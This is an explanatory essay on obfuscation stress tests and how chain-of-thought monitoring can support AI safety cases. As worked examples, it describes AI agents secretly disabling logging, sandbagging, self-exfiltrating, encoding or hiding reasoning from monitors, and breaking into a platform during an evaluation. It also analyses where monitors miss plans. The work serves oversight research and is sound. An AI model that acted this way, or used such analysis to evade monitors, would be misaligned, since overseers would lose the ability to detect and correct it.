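# Obfuscation Stress Tests as Evidence in Safety Cases Based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring

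## Safety cases, reasoning monitors and obfuscation tests

An obfuscation stress test is an evaluation in which researchers give an AI model a forbidden task and a reason to hide it, then check whether a monitor detects what the model did. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first one's chain of thought (CoT), the text a reasoning model writes for itself before and between its actions or answers. AI developers already run such monitors on working systems. Stress test results can be used in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. How strongly the results support that argument depends on several premises that the test does not establish.

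Suppose a company uses a coding agent for routine software work. The agent can edit the company's code, run commands and change the settings of surrounding services, including a logging service that records what every program on the network does. An engineer asks the agent to speed up a slow billing script. While doing this, the agent could also switch off the logging service, leaving no record of its later actions. An engineer who looked only at the finished script might never find out.

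### What a monitor reads

Before reasoning models, users told language models to think step by step to get them to reason in writing. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought without being asked, because its developer has trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. The score normally depends only on the final result, so training favours reasoning that helps the model reach its answer, and nobody penalises the model for what the reasoning contains. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives this as the main reason to expect the chain of thought to be informative. The billing agent, for example, might write that the script queries the database once per row, that one batched query would do, and that it should run the tests first. If it also meant to disable logging, the hope is that it would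 mention the logging service in the same text.

A CoT monitor reads that text and flags signs of harmful intent or planning. The company can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case to a person. Monitors differ in scope, meaning what they read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, uses three scopes. A CoT-only monitor reads the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, the outputs, and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues) and their results. A full-context monitor reads all of this, and OpenAI runs this kind on Astra in production.

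An action-only monitor might do well enough on the logging example, since the command that stops the service is in the record. It does worse where the harm lies in the intention. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, where a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, provides some direct evidence that the reasoning adds information. In its experiment, monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of its successful hidden tasks on average when they could not see its reasoning, and in 80% when they could. The reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the monitors saw only summaries of it or because they caught that model very often anyway. The experiment was small (six main tasks and nine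 hidden ones), and METR presents it as preliminary.

### A new and fragile opportunity

The best-known proposal for building a safety measure on this text is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It calls CoT monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". The opportunity was new because earlier chat models wrote their reasoning on request, under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. A reasoning model's chain of thought is not under that pressure, or at least not directly, so it may contain things the developer trains the outputs not to show.

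Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such text might reveal misbehaviour. The first is that some tasks require the model to reason in writing. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token (a word or piece of a word). A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the tokens already written, so a long enough series of dependent steps must go through the chain of thought, which serves as a kind of working memory. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they could manage without it. This tendency helps catch misbehaviour today, but it might disappear in a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning.

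Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will succeed. The architecture forces some information into the text, but it doesn't force that information to be readable. The text is readable by default because models learn to use natural language from human writing. The incriminating part of the reasoning might also stay inside the model while the harmless part is written out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) addresses this last gap and reports failures on questions that the model needed its chain of thought to answer. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning, such as stopping a logging service, which can take one short command.

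The fragility comes from training choices. Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the text drift away from legible English. A developer who grades the chain of thought itself, for length, style or inoffensiveness, may teach the model to write something other than its actual reasoning. Grading only the final answers can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the chain of thought. New architectures might reason in internal vectors and write nothing down. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy. They also listed whether models can obfuscate their reasoning on purpose as an open problem, and suggested stress tests to find out.

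### Monitorability, faithfulness and controllability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor sees. It depends on both the monitor and the model, so a better monitor or a model that writes more clearly raises it.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than monitorability because the text must report the true causes of an answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of text that is monitorable but not fully faithful. A model doing long multiplication doesn't need to write out 2×2=4, so it skips that step in its chain of thought. The text is then an incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor that doesn't need the step either can still follow it. Conversely, if the coding agent recorded all its reasons in a private shorthand, its text would be faithful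 but useless to the monitor. A safety measure depends on the monitor's success rather than on faithfulness, and Guan and colleagues add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

CoT controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with over 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The highest score in that study was 15.4%, though GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher. High scores are a warning sign, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it for a monitor. But a controllable model can still be easy to monitor, as when an agent told to use only lowercase letters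 writes "i will stop the logging service". An agent might also fail every such instruction and still be hard to monitor, because training that rewarded brevity has led it to write almost nothing before it acts. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which instruction and which monitorability evaluation were used.

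### Scoring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor's performance. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful runs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags wrongly, and one minus that figure is the true-negative rate. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations combine them in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as a plain product:

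$$
\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}
$$

Suppose a monitor reads 100 runs in which the coding agent disabled the logging service and 400 in which it only did its work. It flags 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Recall is 0.90, the false-positive rate is 20/400 = 0.05, the true-negative rate is 0.95, and g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

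The product does not distinguish misses from false alarms. A monitor that flagged 95 of the harmful runs and 40 of the harmless ones would also score 0.855, with half as many misses and twice as many false alarms. Anyone arguing that a monitor will catch sabotage needs the two rates separately.

The score is also less direct than it looks on some evaluations. OpenAI's suite has three kinds of evaluation. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In process evaluations, it identifies which solution steps the model took. In intervention evaluations, researchers change the model's input, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. Researchers can't label any single run with certainty in this third kind. If the hinted answer appears in 20%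 of runs without the hint and 50% with it, the effect is 30 percentage points. The hint therefore accounts for about three fifths of the hinted answers in the second group, but researchers can't tell which ones.

With 30 runs on each side, chance alone can produce an apparent effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and score the monitor only on the other 40%. Under this rule, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to come from questions whose effects were too small to score.

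### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of writing safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to show that a system was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a developer could follow every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. A reviewer then examines the argument, and a regulator or a board decides.

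Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the coding agent, the objective (the top-level claim) might be that the chance of it disabling the logging service undetected is below some figure. The argument is the reasoning for why a monitor keeps the chance below that figure, and test results are the evidence. The scope specifies the model, the monitor, the agent's permissions and the period for which the claim holds. If any of these changes, the safety case needs to be reassessed.

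Critics have long said that safety cases can give false assurance, because a tidy argument may leave out the hazard that matters and the reviewer may not notice. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend that regulators also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the discussion of safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

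Clymer and colleagues sort the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds, and illustrate them with reasons why a robber would not steal a diamond.

| Kind of argument | The robber | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | is an infant | could not disable the logging service even with free access to it |
| Control | is in jail | could disable it, but permissions or monitors would prevent the harm |
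| Trustworthiness | does not steal | could disable it unhindered, but reliably will not |
| Deference | is no threat, according to the head of the security firm | is safe, according to an AI adviser with a record of sound judgement |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments further down this list as models become more powerful. An inability argument is the easiest to make, but it fails once the model is clearly capable of the harmful action. A coding agent with administrator rights can stop a service, so its developer needs at least a control argument.

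CoT monitoring fits most naturally in control arguments. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, also sees a use for it in trustworthiness arguments, where testers would search a model's reasoning for bad tendencies before release. His control argument has two parts, one about what the model can do without its chain of thought and one about the monitor.

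A developer making a control argument has to assume that some models will look for the best available way around the safeguards. Agents in ordinary traffic seldom try to hide anything, so a monitor's record there is weak evidence of how well it would catch such a model. The developer needs to test the monitor on runs in which the agent is trying to hide something.

### How a stress test runs

With the coding agent, a test would go as follows.

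1. Researchers give the agent a main task, an ordinary piece of work such as speeding up the billing script.
2. They add a forbidden side task, here disabling the logging service, and tell the agent to keep it hidden from the monitor.
3. The agent works in an isolated copy of the company's systems, so that the sabotage harms nothing.
4. The researchers remove the side-task instruction from the record. A monitor that could read it would know what to look for, and in deployment no such instruction would exist.
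5. A program inspects the copied systems and establishes whether the logging service is in fact off.
6. The monitor reads the record within its scope and gives a verdict.

The sabotage test in the Astra system card follows this pattern closely. OpenAI took partly finished coding sessions from its own employees, simulated the surrounding services, and gave the agent side tasks such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights. In one variant the agent got step-by-step instructions for the side task, and in the other it had to work out a method itself. The same design lets researchers compare CoT-only, action-only and full-context monitors.

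METR's monitors score each run between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it is, and flag runs that score above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only a main task. Without a limit on false alarms, a monitor could catch all misbehaviour simply by flagging every run.

The model passes if the rate at which it completes the side task undetected stays within a stated limit. This rate can be calculated over all runs or only over those in which the side task succeeded. If an agent disables logging in 50 of 200 runs and the monitor catches 40 of them, the 10 it misses are 5% of all runs but 20% of the runs in which the sabotage succeeded. Under a 10% limit, the agent passes only if the rate is calculated over all runs. That calculation makes the monitor look better than it is when the agent is clumsy or refuses to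 take part, as OpenAI's o3-pro almost always did on certain side tasks in METR's experiment. If an agent completed the sabotage in all 200 runs and the monitor still caught 80% of them, 40 runs, or 20%, would go undetected.

METR found that models able to complete longer tasks were better at doing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and also better at catching side tasks when they served as the monitor. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's abilities partly predicted how often the agent evaded detection. Passing the test with one monitor therefore doesn't by itself show that a weaker monitor would be adequate, or that the same monitor would catch a stronger agent.

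## The argument from a passed test to a deployed monitor

A pass applies to one model, one monitor and a set of tasks that researchers picked. To rely on the monitor, a developer has to make the wider claim that it will catch the harmful plans the model attempts in ordinary use. Schulz has sketched how one could argue for that claim.

### Schulz's two-part argument

Any argument of this kind treats the absence of certain thoughts from the text as evidence that the model doesn't have them. If the monitor finds no sign of a plan to disable logging, the developer concludes that the coding agent has no such plan. Schulz concedes that this inference is weak in general. Considerations that the text never mentions can determine a model's answer, and some of the text may be justification that played no part in producing the answer.

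He therefore relies on a distinction that Google DeepMind researchers drew between reasoning the model needs in order to get a result and reasoning it writes alongside a result it could have reached anyway. On his reading of the evidence, current models report their steps faithfully when they need them, and nobody should trust them to when they don't. (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* has since reported exceptions.) This gives him an argument in two parts:

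1. Without its chain of thought, the model is unable to carry out the dangerous act.
2. If the chain of thought does make the act possible, the monitor can detect the reasoning that leads to it.

The first claim is an inability argument about a version of the model that can't reason in writing, and the second is a control argument. Schulz's example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the developer's servers. The developer would run its usual tests for this capability while preventing the model from reasoning in writing, and show that the model fails them. The developer would then show that a monitor flags the model whenever it reasons about escaping.

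The logging example fits less well, because stopping a service can take one short command and the inability claim is probably false for that act. Schulz says that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case that doesn't rely on CoT monitoring. Here, that case could rest on denying the agent permission to stop the service. The two-part argument may still cover a longer plan that includes the command. For example, an agent that switched off logging to copy protected files over several days, without setting off other alarms, would have a lot to reason through.

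The argument doesn't require the chain of thought to be a faithful account of everything the model computes. The text may include reasoning that played no part in the answer, which could cause false alarms but doesn't help a dangerous plan get past the monitor. The model may also compute much that it doesn't write down, as long as this is not enough for the dangerous act. The tests behind the inability claim are meant to check this by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning while leaving it free to compute internally. If the model then fails at the act, unwritten computation alone is not enough.

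Korbak and colleagues likewise say that an incomplete chain of thought can be valuable, but as an additional layer of safety. Schulz wants to base much of the safety case on the chain of thought, which exposes a gap between the two parts of his argument. A model may need its chain of thought and still leave out the incriminating steps. The developer therefore has to show that the model needs to write reasoning that reveals the plan, not just that it needs to write reasoning.

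### Six premises

With that correction, the argument from a pass to a deployed monitor needs six premises.

1. Coverage: the tests represent the harmful plans and conditions of deployment.
2. Necessity: the model cannot carry out those plans without writing down reasoning that reveals them.
3. No encoded reasoning: a reader of the text can recognise that reasoning for what it is.
4. Best effort: in the test, the model tried as hard as it could to complete the task undetected.
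5. Recall: the deployed monitor flags a large enough share of the harmful runs, at a false-positive rate the developer can live with.
6. Response in time: after a flag, someone or something stops the plan before it does the harm.

A pass directly supports the claims that the agent doesn't encode its reasoning and that the monitor has adequate recall, but only jointly and only for the tasks tested. Suppose the coding agent completes the sabotage in 200 runs and the monitor catches it in 196. The monitor missed 2% of the attempts on this task, though that is only an estimate of the true miss rate. In those four runs, the agent may have encoded its reasoning, or the monitor may have misread plain English. The developer can't tell which from the score alone, but needs to know in order to improve the result, because a more careful monitor will help with misreading and may not help with encoding.

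Even this support depends on the choice of task. If the agent could carry out the sabotage without written reasoning, a full-context monitor might have caught it from the command alone. The pass would then be evidence that the monitor can catch sabotage from the agent's actions, and the developer would have learned little about whether the agent's reasoning was readable.

The other premises need evidence from outside the test. For coverage, the developer has to compare its tests with what could go wrong in use, and it can misjudge this even after a good deal of testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, during which staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added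 monitoring of whole trajectories (the full sequence of a model's steps) before restoring limited access. The developer of an obfuscation test also has to guess in advance what the model will do, although these were not failures of such a test in particular.

The evidence that written reasoning is necessary comes from testing the model's capabilities without it. Claiming that the model made its best effort requires some reason to think it was not sandbagging, because a model that conceals its ability to evade a monitor will pass the stress test easily.

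Whether the response comes in time depends on how the company handles alerts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That may be soon enough to stop a slow attempt to copy protected files. But if the process keeps running during the review, an agent that has switched off the logging service could work unrecorded for most of that time.

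### The chance that a plan gets through

It helps to put a rate on each premise, even an invented one, because the premises don't matter equally. Let *m* be the probability that a harmful plan gets through once the model attempts it, either because the monitor misses it or because the response comes too late. Then

$$
m = 1 - (1-u)(1-l)\,\big[\,n(1-a) + (1-n)(1-e)(1-r)\,\big]
$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the monitor flags a plan of a kind the tests cover. A share *n* of these plans needs no revealing reasoning, so the monitor can judge them only by their actions, and it misses a share *a* of them. The remaining plans need such reasoning. The model encodes it in a share *e* of them, and the monitor misses a share *r* of those where it is readable. Outside the brackets, *u* is the share of plans that the tests do not cover, all of which the formula counts as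 missed, and *l* is the share of flagged plans for which the response is late.

Best effort has no symbol of its own because it is the condition under which the developer may use its test results as estimates of *e* and *r*.

Suppose *u* = 0.05, *l* = 0.02, *n* = 0.10, *a* = 0.30 and *e* = *r* = 0.01. These values are invented, with *e* and *r* chosen to resemble a good test result. The bracket comes to 0.07 + 0.882 = 0.952, and multiplying by 0.95 × 0.98 gives 0.886, so *m* is about 11.4%. Out of 1,000 attempted plans, the losses are as follows.

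| Why the plan gets through | Symbols | Plans per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It falls outside the tests | *u* | 50.0 |
| It needs no revealing reasoning, and the monitor misses it from the actions | *n*, *a* | 28.5 |
| The model encodes the reasoning, or the monitor misses readable reasoning | *e*, *r* | 17.0 |
| The monitor flags it, but the response is late | *l* | 18.1 |
| Total | | 113.6 |

The stress test measures only the 17 plans in the third row. A monitor that never missed readable reasoning (*r* = 0) would lower *m* only from 11.4% to 10.5%. If the model also never encoded anything, *m* would still be 9.7%, the lowest that any stress test result could take it. If half the plans needed no revealing reasoning (*n* = 0.50), *m* would rise to about 21.8% with the same test results. The monitor in this example also sees actions. A CoT-only monitor would miss every plan that needs no revealing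 reasoning, so *a* would be 1 and *m* about 17.9%.

If the best-effort premise is false, the resulting error can be larger than that from any of these changes. Suppose the model held back in the test and could encode its reasoning in 30% of cases instead of 1%. The developer would still calculate 11.4%, but the true figure would be about 35%.

Some of the formula's simplifications make the monitor look worse than it is. A real monitor would surely catch some plans of a kind that nobody tested. If it flagged half of them, *m* would fall to about 8.9%. The formula also leaves out detection from actions when the plan involves reasoning, though a full-context monitor that missed a plan in the text might still flag the command.

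Other simplifications make the monitor look more effective than it is. The formula treats the rates as unrelated, so a late response is equally likely for every kind of plan, but a plan that takes one command probably needs little reasoning and also leaves little time to react. More seriously, *u* and *n* are fixed shares, as if the model drew its plans at random. A model that wanted to succeed would prefer plans that were more likely to work. If it always chose a tested kind of plan that needed no revealing reasoning (*u* = 0 and *n* = 1), *m* would be about 31%, and if it found a kind outside the tests, its success would be certain under the formula.

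The result also applies to a single attempt and doesn't indicate how often a model will attempt sabotage. To get the expected number of undetected sabotages, a developer has to multiply the result by the number of attempts, which it knows even less about than the other quantities.

There is good reason not to put such a figure in a real safety case without a wide range around it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) considered numerical measures of how strongly a set of evaluations supported a developer's claims. They decided against reporting point estimates because the inputs were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The formula has the same problems, but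 it can show a developer where further evidence would make the most difference, which with these values is mostly outside the stress test.

### Monitoring in deployment and before release

Everything so far concerns a monitor that runs throughout deployment. Schulz also describes a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer monitors the chain of thought only during red teaming, the period before release when testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If an extensive search finds nothing, then under this argument the developer could release the model without a monitor.

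A monitor needs a stronger test result for use in deployment than for use in red teaming, mainly because in deployment it has to succeed every time. Suppose a monitor catches only half of the runs in which a model reasons about sabotage, and its misses are independent. If ten such runs occur during red teaming, the monitor has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of catching at least one, and one may be enough to stop the release. If ten such runs occur in deployment before anyone steps in, the monitor has the same chance of missing at least one.

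However, assuming that the monitor's misses are independent across runs overstates how well it works before release. If the model has one reliable way of hiding a certain kind of plan, the monitor will miss the plan in all ten runs for the same reason.

The two settings also differ in what the model may have read. A deployed model will probably come across text that explains how to hide reasoning, including research papers on the subject. Schulz therefore argues that a test for deployment must give the model every kind of help a prompt can supply. If any prompt enables the model to evade the monitor, the developer has to assume the model can do so, and the control argument fails. Before release, testers choose what the model reads, so they can withhold such material or give the monitor the same information. A model that evades the monitor only with expert help would fail the test for deployment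 but might still be acceptable for red teaming.

This standard is strict and may be hard for any capable model to meet. A single successful prompt also does not obviously invalidate the whole safety case, since the model would have to encounter a similar prompt in deployment and have a reason to use it. A developer could try to estimate how likely this is, but the estimate would rely on the developer's control over what a widely used model reads, and that control is limited.

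People can read suspicious transcripts themselves when there are few of them, as there may be in red teaming. In wide deployment, monitoring has to run mostly without humans, so an automated monitor, and not only a careful person, must be able to follow the reasoning. Schulz adds that AI monitors may one day be able to follow reasoning that people can't. The developer would then be relying on the monitor's verdict, and the safety case might become one based on deference.

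When a monitor is used only before release, there are no deployment alerts to respond to, but nothing will catch a bad tendency that red teaming missed. The developer therefore has to argue that testing would have revealed any such tendency and that the model won't acquire one later. Schulz also points out that when developers use a monitor to find misaligned behaviour and then correct it, they select for the kinds of misalignment that the monitor doesn't detect. A clean result after five rounds of finding and fixing problems is therefore weaker evidence than a clean result on the first attempt.

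### Google DeepMind's inability argument

A developer can avoid most of these premises if its model is weak enough. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that does not depend on a CoT monitor. The safety case is meant to show that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

The argument has two steps. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and it would also need situational awareness, meaning that it understands and can make use of its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If *H* stands for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for situational awareness, the form is

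$$
H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H
$$

The inference is valid, and the developer needs to show only that the model falls short on one of the two abilities. The evidence for the second step was a set of evaluations. The stealth tasks resemble the side tasks of an obfuscation test. In one stealth task, the model works as a personal assistant and has to make the user miss an important meeting without getting caught. The most capable models that Google DeepMind tested completed 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational awareness challenges.

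This argument is simpler than one from CoT monitoring because it needs no claims about whether the reasoning is readable, how often a monitor misses something or how quickly staff react. It assumes only ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring. Like the monitoring argument, it needs tests that represent the real danger and a model that did its best on them. It is also short-lived. Barrett and colleagues observe that situational awareness and some of what underlies stealth make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to build the abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold. They argue that the safety case should state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Google DeepMind expected to turn to CoT monitoring once its models became capable of scheming.

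Barrett and colleagues reviewed this safety case externally, with six reviewers and about four person-months of work. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top-human stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The verdict may be somewhat harsh, because they held the document to the standard of a real deployment decision without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. But a developer arguing from a passed obfuscation test also has to infer behavior in deployment from results on test tasks, and can expect its evidence to support the deployment claim less strongly.

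The review also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed, although nobody was hiding anything.

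Neither incident involved a scheming AI, and Barrett and colleagues offer them only as counterexamples to a claim about what severe harm requires. But they also raise two problems for CoT monitoring. An agent with that kind of access might need very little reasoning to do great damage, which would make *n* large. The response might also come too late. At Knight Capital, a team with 30 minutes to assess an alert could have used two thirds of the time in which the firm sent those orders.

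### What safety engineering expects of the evidence

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, have a more basic objection to safety cases for frontier AI, which is that existing proposals mostly argue a system is safe to release because the developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird strikes an engine is one step among many. A safety case should likewise gather evidence from early development until the system goes out of service.

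For CoT monitoring, much of that evidence would come from training. The developer knows whether it penalised long chains of thought, graded their content or trained the model against a monitor. If it did none of these, a stress test that finds no encoded reasoning in the finished model is more credible. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the question even earlier, before they commit to an architecture that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow.

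Safety engineers also identify hazards before deciding what to test. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual process. The developer identifies what could cause harm and removes the hazard if possible, or otherwise reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm. A named risk owner then has to accept the remaining, or residual, risk or spend more resources on reducing it. Under British regulation, this risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In these terms, a CoT monitor reduces a risk, and *m* describes part of the residual risk. A reviewer would want to know why the developer could not remove the hazard instead.

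Feakins and colleagues criticise one published safety case template for attaching evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the evidence supports the claim. A developer that wrote "the monitor will catch sabotage" and cited only a passed stress test would be making the same mistake, since the six premises are the argument that connects the test to the claim. Without that argument, the safety case risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

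They accept qualitative arguments and think many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to systems as uncertain as frontier AI models.

Their emphasis on the whole life of a system looks more pressing after the events of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed the incident, warns of growing risks from developing and testing such models internally, and describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. A safety case that starts on release day would leave out internal development and testing, including any harm the model did during the tests meant to support the case.

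For the coding agent, a hazard analysis would probably begin with its administrator rights. If the company could remove the permissions that allow one-command sabotage, and this cut the share of plans needing no revealing reasoning from 0.10 to 0.02, *m* would fall from 11.4% to about 9.3%, a slightly larger drop than a perfect stress test result would bring.

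## What a pass shows about the model

When a monitor catches the coding agent in every run of a stress test, the agent may be unable to hide what it is doing, or it may not have tried very hard. Both produce the same score, so to tell them apart, a developer has to look at what the researchers asked the agent to do and how much help they gave it.

### Unable or unwilling

Inability means that the agent could not get the sabotage past the monitor however hard it tried, while disinclination means that it could but tends not to. A control argument has to establish inability. Evidence of disinclination fits better in a trustworthiness argument, and it holds only as long as the agent's inclinations stay the same, which a new system prompt or further training might change.

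The instructions in a test largely determine which claim the result can support.

| What the researchers give the agent | If the monitor catches it | If it gets past the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The side task alone | It tends to write down what it is doing | It leaves out the evidence without being asked |
| Also the news that a monitor is reading | Knowing this does not make it less open | It hides when watched, without an order to |
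| Also an order to hide the side task | It cannot hide the task on request, if it really tried | It can hide the task on request |
| Also information, advice and practice | It cannot hide the task even with that help, if it really tried | It can hide the task with help, and perhaps without |

Only the tests that tell the agent to hide from the monitor give evidence about whether it is unable to. The other tests can still reveal problems. In one test, OpenAI found that Astra became harder to monitor just from learning about the monitor.

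A test of whether a model is inclined to evade a monitor can badly misjudge how well it could do so. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, unusual control over its own reasoning by fine-tuning it on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. The training data contained no examples of evading a monitor. They then gave the original and retrained models hidden side tasks, with GPT-5.5 as a CoT-only monitor. Monitorability, measured as g-mean² over the runs in which the side task succeeded, was 0.94 for the original model. For the retrained model, it was 0.68 without an order to hide and 0.22 with one. A developer who tested the retrained model only without the order would have missed the drop to 0.22.

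The original model's score changed relatively little when the researchers told it to hide, so the milder test happened to give about the right answer for that model. But the developer would have needed to run the stricter test to know that.

### How much help the agent had

An agent that fails to evade the monitor with a lot of help would almost certainly fail without that help. But if researchers tell the agent nothing about the monitor, it may get caught only because it lacks a fact that it could learn in its first week of deployment. More help therefore makes a pass stronger evidence that the agent can't evade the monitor in deployment, and makes a failure weaker evidence that it can.

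Schulz's standard for wide deployment covers every aid that a prompt can supply, but no other kind of aid. It is limited to prompts because a prompt does not change the model's weights, so whatever the agent does after reading one, it could already do given the right text.

Training is different because it changes the weights. If an agent evades the monitor after training, that shows what the model could become, which may differ considerably from the current model. Schulz cites evidence from Emmons and colleagues (2025) that enough reinforcement learning against a monitor produces complete evasion. A test that allowed unlimited training would therefore fail every model. To interpret a result, evaluators need to know how much training the evasion took and whether the model went through anything comparable during development. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison of training in the test with training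 in development an open problem.

A developer can test only the prompts that someone thought of or a search program found, not every possible prompt, so they can approach the strict standard but never fully meet it. They also can't rely on another model's result. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that under strong pressure some models hid their objectives from monitors while others of comparable capability did not.

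### Which runs count

Suppose the coding agent's side task is to switch off the logging service, and it fails in every run of a test. The monitor never had a successful sabotage to catch, so the result is not evidence that the agent can't hide one. If next year's version is better at administering servers, we can't infer from the old result whether the monitor can catch it.

For this reason, researchers usually calculate the monitor's recall only over runs in which the side task succeeded, as Yong and colleagues did. One of OpenAI's sandbagging tests, described below, had no such runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The model did not underperform on a software benchmark even when instructed to, and OpenAI gives no recall figure for it there.

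Failed runs can still be informative if hiding caused the failure. An agent that needs to write down a plan to carry it out will tend to fail if it keeps the plan out of its chain of thought. To detect this, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same side task without the instruction to hide it.

Suppose the agent completes the sabotage in 150 of 200 runs without an order to hide it and in 40 of 200 with one, and the monitor catches 30 of those 40. The monitor then misses 25% of the successful runs, which is poor. But the agent also succeeds 110 fewer times when ordered to hide the sabotage, which suggests that it has trouble carrying out the sabotage and concealing it at once. If it had succeeded 40 times in both groups, there would be no such evidence. The drop might have other causes, such as the agent refusing an instruction that sounds more sinister, so someone has to read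 the failed runs as well.

In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, the retrained model was only slightly less successful at the side tasks when it was ordered to hide them. It had not simply abandoned the tasks, so its low monitorability score reflects real concealment.

### How much a clean record proves

A monitor that catches every sabotage in a test may still miss some in future. If *p* is the true miss rate and the runs are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* successful sabotage runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

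$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

| Successful sabotage runs, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

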